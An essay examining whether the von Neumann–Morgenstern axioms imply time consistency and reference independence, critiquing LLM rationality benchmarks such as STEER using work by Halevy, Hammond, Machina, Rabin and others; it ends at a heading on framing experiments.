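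The last two fields can reward opposite behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so when the game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure rationality by the rate of defection, both in a single game and over a fixed number of rounds. In their tests of group behaviour, the game has no final round, and they measure how close the players come to the highest payoffs they could have earned, so steady cooperation earns a high score.

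Game theory partly justifies this difference. When a game has no final round, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect if the other does, so cooperating can be rational for each of them. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of that game. Two models that always defected would each be playing a best reply to the other, yet they would score low on efficiency. The measure for group behaviour assesses how well the group does, not whether each member chooses rationally.

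The choice of standard could explain part of the results. Most of the models scored below humans in game theory, but almost all scored above humans in the games of cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the strategic games were too complex for most LLMs. A tendency to cooperate would also lead to low scores in four of the six games (the one-shot and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a game about contributing to a public good), because cooperating or contributing reduces the score in those games. It would not explain the models' weak results in the "beauty contest", a game in which players have to predict one another's guesses.

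## Do the axioms imply consistency over time?

The vNM axioms apply to one date at a time, so they imply time consistency only if we add premises about how an agent's preferences on one day relate to its preferences on another. Raman and colleagues, however, name time consistency as a consequence of the axioms.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up time consistency with two related properties, stationarity and time invariance. Some tests measure stationarity but report the result as time consistency.

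### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) gives the agent a separate preference relation for each date and defines the three properties in terms of these relations. For example, an agent might answer three questions, two today and one in ten weeks.

| When the agent answers | Sooner reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 today | $110 in week 1 |
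| Today | $100 in week 10 | $110 in week 11 |
| Week 10 | $100 in week 10 | $110 in week 11 |

Stationarity requires the two answers given today to match. If the agent takes the sooner reward in one choice, it must take the sooner reward in the other, because the choices differ only by a ten-week delay added to both rewards.

Time consistency requires the two answers about weeks 10 and 11 to match. The rewards and their calendar dates are the same, and only the date of the answer differs.

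Time invariance requires the agent to choose between "$100 now" and "$110 in a week" the same way whenever the choice is offered. An agent that prefers the immediate $100 today must also prefer it when offered the same choice in week 10. Halevy describes such preferences as using "stopwatch time", since the delay before each payment matters but the calendar date does not.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Each one requires a different pair of the three answers to match, and if two pairs match, all three answers are the same. The proof works for any two rewards and any two dates on which the agent answers.

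If we assume time invariance, stationarity and time consistency therefore imply each other. Halevy argues that most of the literature made this assumption, and so treated failures of stationarity as evidence of time inconsistency. STEER's question about $10 and $20 needs the same assumption to test time consistency, because the agent gives both answers on the same day.

Rationality does not obviously require time invariance, though. A tenant whose rent is due today may take $100 now over $110 in a week. She has no rent to pay in week 10, so she would rather have $110 in week 11 than $100 in week 10, and she still prefers the $110 when week 10 arrives. Her preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but she carries out her plan to wait for the $110.

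Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example that doesn't involve money. Someone likes a glass of wine now and then, but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants wine today. She knows she will have wine in nine days, so she doesn't want any in ten. This violates stationarity. When that day comes, she still doesn't want any, having had wine the day before, so she is time-consistent.

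Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions implicitly assume separability, meaning that the value of a reward at one time does not depend on what comes before or after it. Halevy explicitly denies making this assumption. The proof is valid either way, but Schwarz raises a fair concern about applying it. If we describe the drinker's options as whole histories, including the past, her tastes never change. Schwarz argues that under that description, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. A tester who asks about "the same reward, ten weeks later" therefore has to make sure that the circumstances around the reward are also the same.

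### An agent that satisfies the axioms and drops its plan

Suppose an agent values x dollars paid in t weeks at

x / (1 + 0.2t).

This is a hyperbolic discount function, a common model of human impatience. The agent values $100 today at 100 and $110 in a week at 110/1.2, or about 91.7, so it takes the $100. It values $100 in ten weeks at 100/3, or about 33.3, and $110 in eleven weeks at 110/3.2, or about 34.4, so it plans to wait for the $110.

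In week 10 the agent applies the same formula, counting from the new present.

| Reward | Value today | Value in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in week 10 | 33.3 | 100 |
| $110 in week 11 | 34.4 | 91.7 |

It now takes the $100 and abandons its plan. Halfway through the wait, in week 5, the $100 is five weeks away and the $110 is six weeks away, and both are worth exactly 50. After that the agent prefers the $100, although it has learned nothing new about either payment.

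The agent can satisfy all four vNM axioms on both dates if it ranks lotteries over dated payments by their expected value on this scale, using today's column today and the other column in week 10. Each column is a fixed set of numbers, and an agent that maximizes the expected value of any fixed set of numbers satisfies the axioms. For example, suppose the agent must choose between a 50% chance of the $100 and a 50% chance of the $110, with nothing otherwise. Today it picks the chance of the $110 (17.2 against 16.7), and in week 10 it picks the chance of the $100 (50 against 45.8). Independence requires both choices, given which of the two rewards the agent prefers on each date.

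No rescaling (a change of unit and zero point) turns 33.3 and 34.4 in one column into 100 and 91.7 in the other, because the order is reversed. An expected-utility agent keeps its plans only if its later utilities are a rescaling of its earlier ones, and the vNM axioms don't require this.

### Exponential discounting and its extra axioms

An exponential discounter values x dollars in t weeks at xβᵗ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. To choose between $100 in week s and $110 a week later, it compares 100βˢ with 110βˢ⁺¹. Dividing both by βˢ leaves 100 and 110β, which do not depend on s. The agent always waits if β is 0.95, because 110β is then 104.5, and never waits if β is 0.85, because 110β is then 93.5. After ten weeks, the value of every future payment has been divided by β¹⁰, so the later utilities are a rescaling of the earlier ones and the agent keeps its plans.

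The economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that an agent that uses the same discount function at every date will keep its plans only if it discounts exponentially. Let D(t) be the weight the agent gives to a payment t weeks away, with D(0) = 1. To keep its plans, the agent must make the same choice between any two payments a week apart whether the first is t weeks away or immediate. This requires D(t + 1)/D(t) to equal D(1)/D(0) for every t. If D(1) is β, then D(t) is βᵗ, which is exponential discounting. For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio is 0.83 for the coming week and 0.94 for the week that starts in ten weeks. Its choice reverses because waiting a week for $110 instead of $100 is worthwhile only when the ratio is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

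Other economists derived exponential discounting from preferences at a single date. In 1982 Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein studied choices between single dated rewards, assuming that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that more money is better and that sooner is better. If preferences are also stationary, they rank rewards by βᵗf(x), where f(x) is the value of getting x immediately. Tjalling Koopmans had used a different version of stationarity in 1960 for endless streams of consumption, in which putting the same first period in front of two streams doesn't change the preference between them. Deriving the discounted sum of utilities that STEER-ME uses also requires a form of separability across periods.

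Neither stationarity nor separability across periods is among the vNM axioms, which apply just as well to outcomes without dates.

Exponential discounting at each date doesn't guarantee time consistency either. An agent might use a β of 0.95 today and 0.85 in week 10. Today it plans to wait for the $110, but in week 10 it takes the $100. Its preferences on each date are stationary and can satisfy the vNM axioms, but they are not time-invariant.

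According to Schwarz, stationarity is not at all plausible as a norm, and Koopmans, Fishburn and Rubinstein acknowledged this. The case for exponential discounting as a standard of rationality therefore depends mostly on time consistency, and that case holds only for agents whose circumstances and tastes never change.

### The Allais choices in two stages

Plans can also fail without any delay, because uncertainty resolves in steps. The Allais choices show this when the draw from the 100 numbered tickets happens in two stages. If the ticket is one of the 89 numbered 12 to 100, the agent gets a fixed prize. If it is one of the first 11, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and K, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Before the draw, the agent plans which it would choose.

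There are two versions of this draw, which differ only in the fixed prize.

| Fixed prize | Planning to take the million gives | Planning to take K gives | Plan that fits the Allais choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | A | B | Take the million |
| Nothing | C | D | Take K |

Once the agent has drawn one of the first 11 tickets, it faces the same two options in both versions. If it considers only those options, it must choose the same way in both, so it will break one of its plans. Many people who prefer A to B would presumably take the certain million. In the version with no fixed prize, they would be abandoning the plan they had made for this situation. If they take K instead, they break their plan in the version with the $1 million prize.

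An expected-utility agent with a stable utility function doesn't have this problem. Before the draw, the fixed prize adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, and after the draw that prize is no longer possible. Either way, the agent only has to compare u(1) with 10/11 u(5) + 1/11 u(0).

### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond turned this observation into a general argument for expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond 1988) models decisions as trees whose branching points are either choices or chance events. Its central premise is called consequentialism, in a narrower sense than in ethics. The premise requires the agent to choose based on the consequences still available, however the tree arranges them. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond as saying that "the structure of the decision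 tree must be irrelevant".

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version of the argument that uses two trees. In the small tree the agent just chooses between lotteries L and M. In the large tree it reaches the same choice with probability p, and otherwise gets a third lottery, N. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent chooses L in the small tree.
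2. By consequentialism, it must also choose L if it reaches that choice in the large tree.
3. The agent's behaviour in each tree has to match its ranking of the overall lotteries, so it must regard pL + (1 − p)N as at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N.

The conclusion is the independence axiom. With continuity, and with a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, it leads to expected utility.

Hammond derives independence from consistent behaviour in decision trees, whereas STEER argues in the opposite direction, from the axioms to time consistency. If Hammond is right, an agent that violates independence must also violate one of his premises. But an agent that satisfies independence may still be time-inconsistent, as the hyperbolic agent is.

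In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina rejected consequentialism. In his view, an agent that violates independence cares about a lottery as a whole, so it has no reason to ignore the parts that didn't happen. Gul and Lantto quote his remark that a risk the agent has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant.

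An agent of this kind can make the Allais choices and carry out both plans. When it draws one of the first 11 tickets, it remembers what the other 89 would have paid. It takes the certain $1 million if they would have paid $1 million, and K if they would have paid nothing. Its second-stage choices depend on the past but always follow its plan. The vNM axioms are therefore not necessary for keeping plans, and the hyperbolic agent shows that they are not sufficient.

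Machina also described a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After her daughter wins the toss, she doesn't toss again, although she has the same options as before. Most people would find that sensible. Gul and Lantto reply that such cases depend on fairness and on prizes that can't be divided, and may have less bearing on rational choice under risk.

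They propose a weaker requirement than Hammond's. If an agent later faces only some of its original options, including one it judged best, it should still be willing to choose that one, because it has neither lost the option it wanted nor gained a new one. They also consider a condition that lets an agent plan for each contingency separately. Suppose a commuter finds two plans equally good and better than any others: driving if it rains and cycling if it's sunny, or taking the bus if it rains and walking if it's sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny must be just as good.

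Gul and Lantto consider agents whose behaviour in decision trees fits a continuous ranking of lotteries in which better odds are always preferred. They show that, for these agents, each of these conditions is equivalent to a property called betweenness. If an agent with this property is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and it allows the Allais choices.

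Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, accepted Machina's definition of consistency and showed that, if the agent's preferences are smooth, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently improbable event. This is because choices after such an event change the original lottery only slightly, and a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes. Any detailed history is improbable, so after many chance events, the remaining choices of an agent of Machina's kind may look much like those of an expected-utility agent. But the agent's history still affects which utility function those choices fit.

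### When an expected-utility agent keeps its plans

With the right premises, the inference in STEER does go through. An agent's expected utility for a plan is the sum, over everything it might learn, of the probability of learning it times the expected utility of the rest of the plan in that case:

EU(plan) = P(E₁) EU(plan given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) EU(plan given Eₙ)

Suppose the agent chose the best plan and then learned E₁, which had a positive probability. If another way of continuing now had a higher expected utility, the agent could have included it in the plan for E₁ and raised the plan's expected utility, so the original plan would not have been the best. The agent therefore can't do better by departing from the plan, though it might do equally well.

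This proof assumes that the agent's utilities for the remaining outcomes are the same as before, or a rescaling of them. The hyperbolic agent violates this assumption. The proof also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by conditional probability. An investor might plan to sell a share if the price falls by half, because such a fall would make bankruptcy likely. If the price does fall and the investor explains it away, he may keep the share even though his goals haven't changed. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent foresaw what it could learn and which options it would have. Someone who plans to take the train and then hears of a cheap flight she had never considered can change her plan without being inconsistent.

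Formal theories of sequential choice tend to state such premises explicitly. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) has one axiom for completeness and transitivity, another for continuity, and a separate one for dynamic consistency. Under this last axiom, if an agent will prefer one continuation to another whatever happens next, it must already prefer the plan with that continuation. The paper also lets preferences depend on the past, for example on habits formed by earlier consumption, so an agent can be consistent without being stationary.

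Requiring time consistency can also mean giving up other reasonable properties. In the utility function that STEER-ME uses, a single number, γ, sets both the aversion to risk and the aversion to uneven spending. A designer might want to set the two separately, since a client who dislikes gambling may not mind spending more in some years than in others. It also seems reasonable for a client to be indifferent to when a risk resolves, so that she doesn't care whether she hears the result of a gamble today or next month. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) notes that standard models cannot in general combine this indifference with time consistency and separate settings for the two aversions.

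### Experiments on language models

Researchers have asked LLMs many questions about sooner and later rewards, but the main experiments measure patience, stationarity or the ability to meet a deadline. They don't test whether a model carries out a plan it made earlier.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the model had discounted the delayed money by half. They fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these discounts, leaving out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential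 fit got worse.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future, because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. The result doesn't show that the models would abandon plans. Every choice was between money now and money later, so the experiment doesn't test stationarity directly. Getting a discount curve from such choices also requires an assumption about the utility of money. An agent that discounted exponentially, but whose utility grew exponentially with the amount of money, would also produce a hyperbola. That would be a strange utility function, but ruling it out requires choices between two delayed rewards.

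Tak and colleagues included some choices of that kind. In one set of questions, the sooner reward, from $11 to $80, was always available today, and the later reward was $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. The other set had seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, and six pairs of dates. In three of the six pairs of dates, both rewards were delayed, for example by 14 and 28 days.

These questions could have tested stationarity by showing whether a model that takes $20 today over $25 in two weeks also takes $20 in two weeks over $25 in four. But Tak and colleagues fitted a curve that uses only the time between the two rewards and the percentage by which the later one is larger. The curve gives the same prediction for both choices, so it assumes stationarity and can't test it.

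Their results raise a more basic doubt about whether the models discount at all. Only Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, clearly required a larger premium for a longer wait, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Most of the other models didn't show the expected pattern. When the smaller Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it required less compensation for longer delays. That is odd if the model is supposed to imitate a person, but the vNM axioms allow an agent to prefer getting its money later.

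*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) compared LLMs with people using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. It summarizes the answers with a hyperbolic discount rate, which was about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models. A reward loses half its value after about 77 days at a rate of 0.013, and after 200 days at 0.005. Writing out its reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present, but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

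They also gave 30 models 960 questions about investments. One option paid $20,000 in six months and the other paid at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, picked the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, picked the six-month option at least 95% of the time. The test measures whether a model picks an option that can achieve a stated goal, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues call "coherence". A model could pass it in every session and still have different preferences from one session to the next.

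Puutio and Do audited GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek against expected utility theory, with 1,600 responses in all, and reported an average time-inconsistency rate of 34%. They used hyperbolic discounting tasks, which in their classic form compare two answers given on the same date. If the models answered in that way, the 34% is a rate of non-stationary choice.

### Why one curve is not enough

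A hyperbolic curve shows how an agent weighs delays today, but not what the agent will do when the date arrives. The agent in the earlier example restarts its formula every week and drops its plan. Another agent could make all the same choices today but keep using today's values, so that in week 10 it still ranks the $110 above the $100. A tester can't distinguish these two agents by asking them questions today about dated sums.

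The second agent may have a good reason for its curve. Halevy points out that future payments carry an implicit risk. Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting but thinks the payer might default, at a constant weekly rate that the agent doesn't know. If its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the chance that the payer hasn't defaulted after t weeks is exactly 1/(1 + 0.2t). An agent that maximizes expected money will then discount hyperbolically.

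Ten weeks without a default are evidence that the rate is low. By week 10, the chance that the payer will survive another week has risen from 0.83 to 0.94. The $110 is then worth about $103, so the agent waits, as it had planned. Its original plan already allowed for what it has learned by then.

Halevy's experiment with first-year university students shows that the distinction matters in practice. In the first session, the students chose between $100 immediately and sums from $99 to $110 a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same sums in five weeks. In a second session four weeks later, they chose again between $100 immediately and the same sums a week later. Halevy counted students as consistent if, for the same two payment dates, they switched to the later payment at the same sum in both sessions.

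| | Time-consistent | Time-inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 41 | 25 |
| Not stationary | 15 | 36 |

Judging time consistency by the first date's answers alone would misclassify 40 of these 117 students. Of the 66 students with stationary choices, 25 later changed their minds, while 15 of the 51 students without stationary choices did not. Counting differences of up to $1 as consistent raises the share of time-consistent students from 48% to about 60%.

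### Testing an agent that remembers its plans

Testing time consistency requires questioning the same agent on at least two dates. A chat model that starts every session afresh can give matching answers, but it has no earlier plan to carry out. An agent with memory can record a plan in week 0 and return to it in week 10. Halevy's three sets of choices would also work for such an agent, and would show whether a reversal accompanies a failure of stationarity, time invariance, or both.

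The tester has to decide whether the agent can see its earlier answer. Halevy didn't show the students their earlier answers, partly so that they wouldn't repeat them just to appear consistent. With an AI agent, it makes sense to run the test both with and without the earlier answer. If the agent keeps its plan only when the plan is in its memory, it is following a plan that its current preferences would not lead it to make. That may be good enough for a user who wants the plan carried out, but it isn't evidence of stable preferences.

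The tester should keep everything else the same, including the model version, the instructions and the user's goals. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. A small change of wording between week 0 and week 10 could therefore look like a change of mind. The tester should also record what the agent learns in the meantime, because new information can be a good reason to change a plan.

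The agent's choices on both dates should have consequences, but it is hard to arrange this without affecting what the agent chooses. If the agent receives both payments, it may choose differently on the second date just to spread its income. If a coin toss decides which date's choice counts, the agent may make matching choices to hedge. Halevy used the coin toss in the main experiment. In a second experiment, with 59 students, only the later choices counted, and the students didn't know beforehand that they would choose again. A similar share of students, 42%, were time-consistent.

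LLMs add a further difficulty because they often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of picking the $110, whatever the date. Two of its answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though its tendencies haven't changed. The tester should therefore repeat each question several times on the same date to measure how often the answers differ by chance, and count only the reversals between dates that exceed that rate.

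The two-stage Allais draw can test whether an agent sticks to a risky plan. The agent states its plan, learns which group its ticket is in, and then chooses. The tester has to run both versions of the draw, let the agent remember the prize it missed, and compare each choice with the agent's own plan. An agent of the kind Machina defends would pass this test even though it violates the independence axiom.

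## Do the axioms imply that reference points do not matter?

Reference independence follows from the axioms only if outcomes are final positions, such as the total wealth an agent ends up with. The vNM theorem applies to lotteries over any set of outcomes, and whoever uses it has to choose that set. If outcomes are final positions, a new starting point or a new wording can't change the agent's ranking as long as those positions stay the same. If outcomes are gains and losses, an agent can satisfy all four axioms and still care a great deal about where it started. Raman and colleagues treat reference independence, like time consistency, as a consequence of the axioms, but it also depends on this choice of outcomes.

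### One choice from two starting points

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of problems that separates these two kinds of outcome. They asked 70 people to imagine that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned, and then to choose between a certain gain and a gamble. They asked another 68 people to imagine that they had received 2,000 pounds, and then to choose between a certain loss and a gamble.

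| Received first | Sure option | Gamble (even chances) | Total with the sure option | Total with the gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gain 500 | Gain 1,000 or nothing | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 84% |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 | Lose 1,000 or nothing | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 31% |

Both groups had the same two options in terms of final wealth. For someone who already owns w and has a utility function u for final wealth, each problem compares

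u(w + 1,500) with ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000).

The comparison has the same result in both problems whatever u is, so only someone exactly indifferent could answer them differently. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84 minus 31) would have switched from the sure option to the gamble.

STEER's question about the reflection effect looks similar, but it has no initial gifts, so its two choices lead to different final positions.

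The theory assumes from the outset that a single relation ≽ ranks the lotteries, however someone describes them. An agent that switches its choice between Kahneman and Tversky's two problems violates this assumption rather than any particular axiom. It has two relations, one for each description, and each can satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence by itself, just as the hyperbolic agent's preferences did on each date.

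### When outcomes are gains and losses

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose an agent counts every dollar lost as two, and someone offers it an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150. It values the bet at

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25,

so it refuses, although the bet gains $25 on average. The agent has given the outcome "$150 up" a utility of 150 and the outcome "$100 down" a utility of −200, and it maximizes the average. That is expected utility, and an agent that always ranks lotteries over gains and losses in this way satisfies all four axioms.

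Doubling the losses doesn't explain Kahneman and Tversky's result, though. This agent values both a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 at −1,000, so it is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the two gains. The result requires what Kahneman and Tversky called diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the step from 0 to 500 matters more than the step from 500 to 1,000, for losses as well as gains. For example, an agent might value a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x.

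| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving 1,000 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| After receiving 2,000 | −44.7 | −31.6 |

This agent takes the sure gain but gambles when facing a loss, as most people did. Its two choices don't conflict if "500 up" and "500 down" are different outcomes.

An agent can be loss-averse and still choose consistently across wordings. Suppose the square-root agent always measures gains and losses from its wealth before the gift. Both problems then offer a gain of 1,500 for certain or an even chance of gaining 1,000 or 2,000. The agent takes the certain gain both times, because it values that gain at 38.7 and the gamble at 38.2. It still refuses the even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150, so it is as loss-averse as before, but rewording the problem no longer changes its choice.

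A trader can exploit an agent that takes its starting point from the latest description of its options. Suppose the agent is sure to end up with 1,500. The trader describes this as 2,000 with a certain loss of 500, and offers to replace that loss with an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, for a small fee. The agent accepts. The trader then describes the same gamble as 1,000 with an even chance of gaining 1,000 more, and offers to replace that chance with a certain gain of 500 for another small fee. The agent accepts again and ends up with its original 1,500, minus two fees. Loss aversion alone doesn't expose an agent to this, because the trader depends on the agent adopting a new starting point each time.

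An agent's refusal of a favourable bet is therefore evidence of caution, or perhaps of loss aversion, but not of inconsistency. To show inconsistency, a tester needs at least two descriptions of the same choice.

### Rabin's theorem

If the axioms allow both kinds of outcome, we need some other argument to choose between them. The economist Matthew Rabin gave a strong one in 2000, when he proved that an agent whose utility depends on final wealth must be absurdly cautious about large bets if it is noticeably cautious about small ones.

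Suppose an agent values each extra dollar no more than the one before and, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Refusing means that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. The last $100 gave at most 10/11 of the utility of the last $110, because the other $10 came earlier and were worth at least as much per dollar. Each $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 just before it.

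Let D be the utility of the last $110 that the agent owns. The next $110 is worth at most (10/11)D, the one after that at most (10/11)²D, and so on. However long this series continues, it never adds up to more than 10D. In the other direction, each $110 that the agent loses costs at least 1.1 times as much utility as the previous $110. Losing $880 (eight steps) costs at least

D(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 11.4D.

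The loss outweighs any gain, so the agent must refuse an even chance of losing $880 or gaining a billion dollars. Rabin's example uses a loss of $1,000.

Rabin showed that the absurdity follows even if we assume the same caution only over a limited range of wealth, and not at levels the agent will never reach. If a risk-averse person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

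A reasonable utility function for wealth is therefore nearly linear over small sums. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts the bet to lose $100 or win $110 if it owns more than $1,100. People with much more wealth than that often refuse such bets, and Rabin concluded that something other than the utility of wealth, such as loss aversion, must explain these refusals.

### Does expected utility have to be about wealth?

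James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's argument applies to one version of expected utility, in which the outcomes are levels of final wealth. In another version the outcomes are changes in wealth, and in a third they are combinations of initial wealth and a change. Rabin's proof links small bets to large ones by placing the same bet at different points on a single utility curve for wealth. If the outcomes are changes, refusing the bet at every level of wealth gives information only about the utilities of losing $100 and gaining $110.

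An agent that gives losses twice the weight of gains refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich it is, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500. It satisfies the axioms and is not absurdly cautious about large sums.

Ariel Rubinstein also argued that economists should not confuse expected utility with the assumption that one ranking of final wealth determines how an agent ranks gains and losses at every starting point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers any set of prizes, and applying it to final wealth adds this separate assumption. Rabin's proof relies heavily on it.

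Cox, Sadiraj and Rubinstein are right that the axioms do not imply reference independence, because none of the four axioms mentions wealth. There is still a good case that an agent should often treat final wealth as the outcome. A client who ends the year with $50,000 can buy the same things whether the account started at $40,000 or $60,000.

Caution about small losses also becomes expensive when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose someone offers the loss-averse agent the bet of $100 against $150 a hundred times, with independent coin tosses. If it considers each bet separately, it refuses them all and gives up an average gain of $2,500. If it took them all, it would have less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. The same agent would accept the hundred bets as a single package, so its behaviour depends on how it groups its outcomes as well as on its reference point, and the axioms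 don't determine either.

Gains and losses may count because people may care about them in their own right. A saver who dreads seeing an account fall isn't making a mistake about what money can buy. This argument has the same weakness as the appeal to regret in the Allais choices. If an agent may add its starting point to the description of an outcome whenever convenient, no pair of answers can count as a framing effect. So the tester has to decide before the test whether a change of starting point matters to the person the agent is acting for.

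### Reference points that move

A theory of gains and losses also needs a rule for setting the reference point. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and gets $3,000 experiences a loss despite being $3,000 richer. In their model, the utility of an outcome is its ordinary value plus a term for how far it exceeds or falls short of the expectation, and a shortfall counts more than an excess of the same size.

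If the expectations were fixed before the choice, each outcome has a fixed utility and the agent satisfies the vNM axioms. This changes if the agent's choice also sets its expectations, a case that Kőszegi and Rabin considered later. For example, suppose the ordinary value of money is its amount, each dollar above the expectation adds one, and each dollar below subtracts two. When the agent chooses a lottery, it then compares each result with everything else the lottery could have paid.

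- $40 for certain is worth 40, because there is nothing to regret or celebrate.
- A 60% chance of $100 is worth 36, which is its average of 60 minus 24 for the net effect of surprises and disappointments.

The agent prefers the certain $40. We can mix each option half and half with a certain $100. The first becomes an even chance of $40 or $100, worth 70 − 15 = 55. The second becomes an 80% chance of $100, worth 80 − 16 = 64. The agent now prefers the second option, which violates independence. So reference dependence in itself is compatible with the axioms, but a reference point that depends on the agent's choice may not be.

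The menu can also move the reference point. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2024) develops a theory of this for several kinds of choice. In decisions about risk, the reference is the safest available option. The agent maximizes expected utility, but a safer reference gives it a more cautious utility function. This can explain the Allais choices. The first pair includes a certain $1 million, so the agent is cautious and takes it. Neither option in the second pair is nearly as safe, so the agent has a less cautious utility function and takes the chance at $5 million.

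While the safest option stays the same, Lim's agent satisfies independence and menu independence, which means that removing options it didn't choose leaves its choice unchanged. When the safest option changes, both conditions can fail. Lim proves that if either condition holds across all menus, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so if one condition fails, the other does too. A tester could check this explanation by adding a safe option that the agent doesn't choose and seeing whether its preference between the others shifts.

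### Buying and selling prices

STEER tests for the endowment effect, in which owning an item makes it seem more valuable, by offering swaps between a wallet and a hat. Whichever item the agent starts with, it is choosing between ending up with the wallet and ending up with the hat. If outcomes are final positions and the agent prefers one item, it should choose that item each time.

Many other tests compare the most an agent would pay for something with the least it would accept to sell it, and treat a higher selling price as a sign of the endowment effect. An answer key that requires the two prices to be equal is stricter than the axioms, even if outcomes are final positions.

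Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, plus ln 2 if it owns a certain painting, and that it has $100. Without the painting, it will pay at most b, where

ln(100 − b) + ln 2 = ln 100,

so b is $50. If it has $100 and already owns the painting, it will sell for no less than s, where

ln(100 + s) = ln 100 + ln 2,

so s is $100.

The selling price is twice the buying price, but the calculation uses no reference point. The prices differ because the buyer and seller face different choices. The buyer compares $50 and a painting with $100 and no painting, while the seller compares $100 and a painting with $200 and no painting. An owner with $100 is better off than a non-owner with $100, so it can afford to ask for more. If the buyer pays $50, it becomes an owner with $50, and its selling price is then also $50.

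The gap between buying and selling prices disappears if utility is linear in money. An agent whose utility is its wealth plus 60 for the painting will pay up to $60 and sell for $60 or more, whatever its wealth. The equal-price answer key therefore depends on the same assumption of linear utility as STEER's answer key for risk aversion.

The premise matters little for cheap goods. Someone with $10,000 and logarithmic utility who would pay at most $5 for a mug would sell it for about a quarter of a cent more than that. Actual gaps between buying and selling prices are far larger. In an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, the median selling price for a mug was $7.12 and the median buying price was $2.87. A third group, the "choosers", could take either a mug or a sum of money. They could end up in the same final positions as the owners, who could keep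 the mug or sell it, but they valued the mug at only $3.12. Comparing owners with choosers tests reference independence without any assumption about the utility of money.

### Framing experiments on language models

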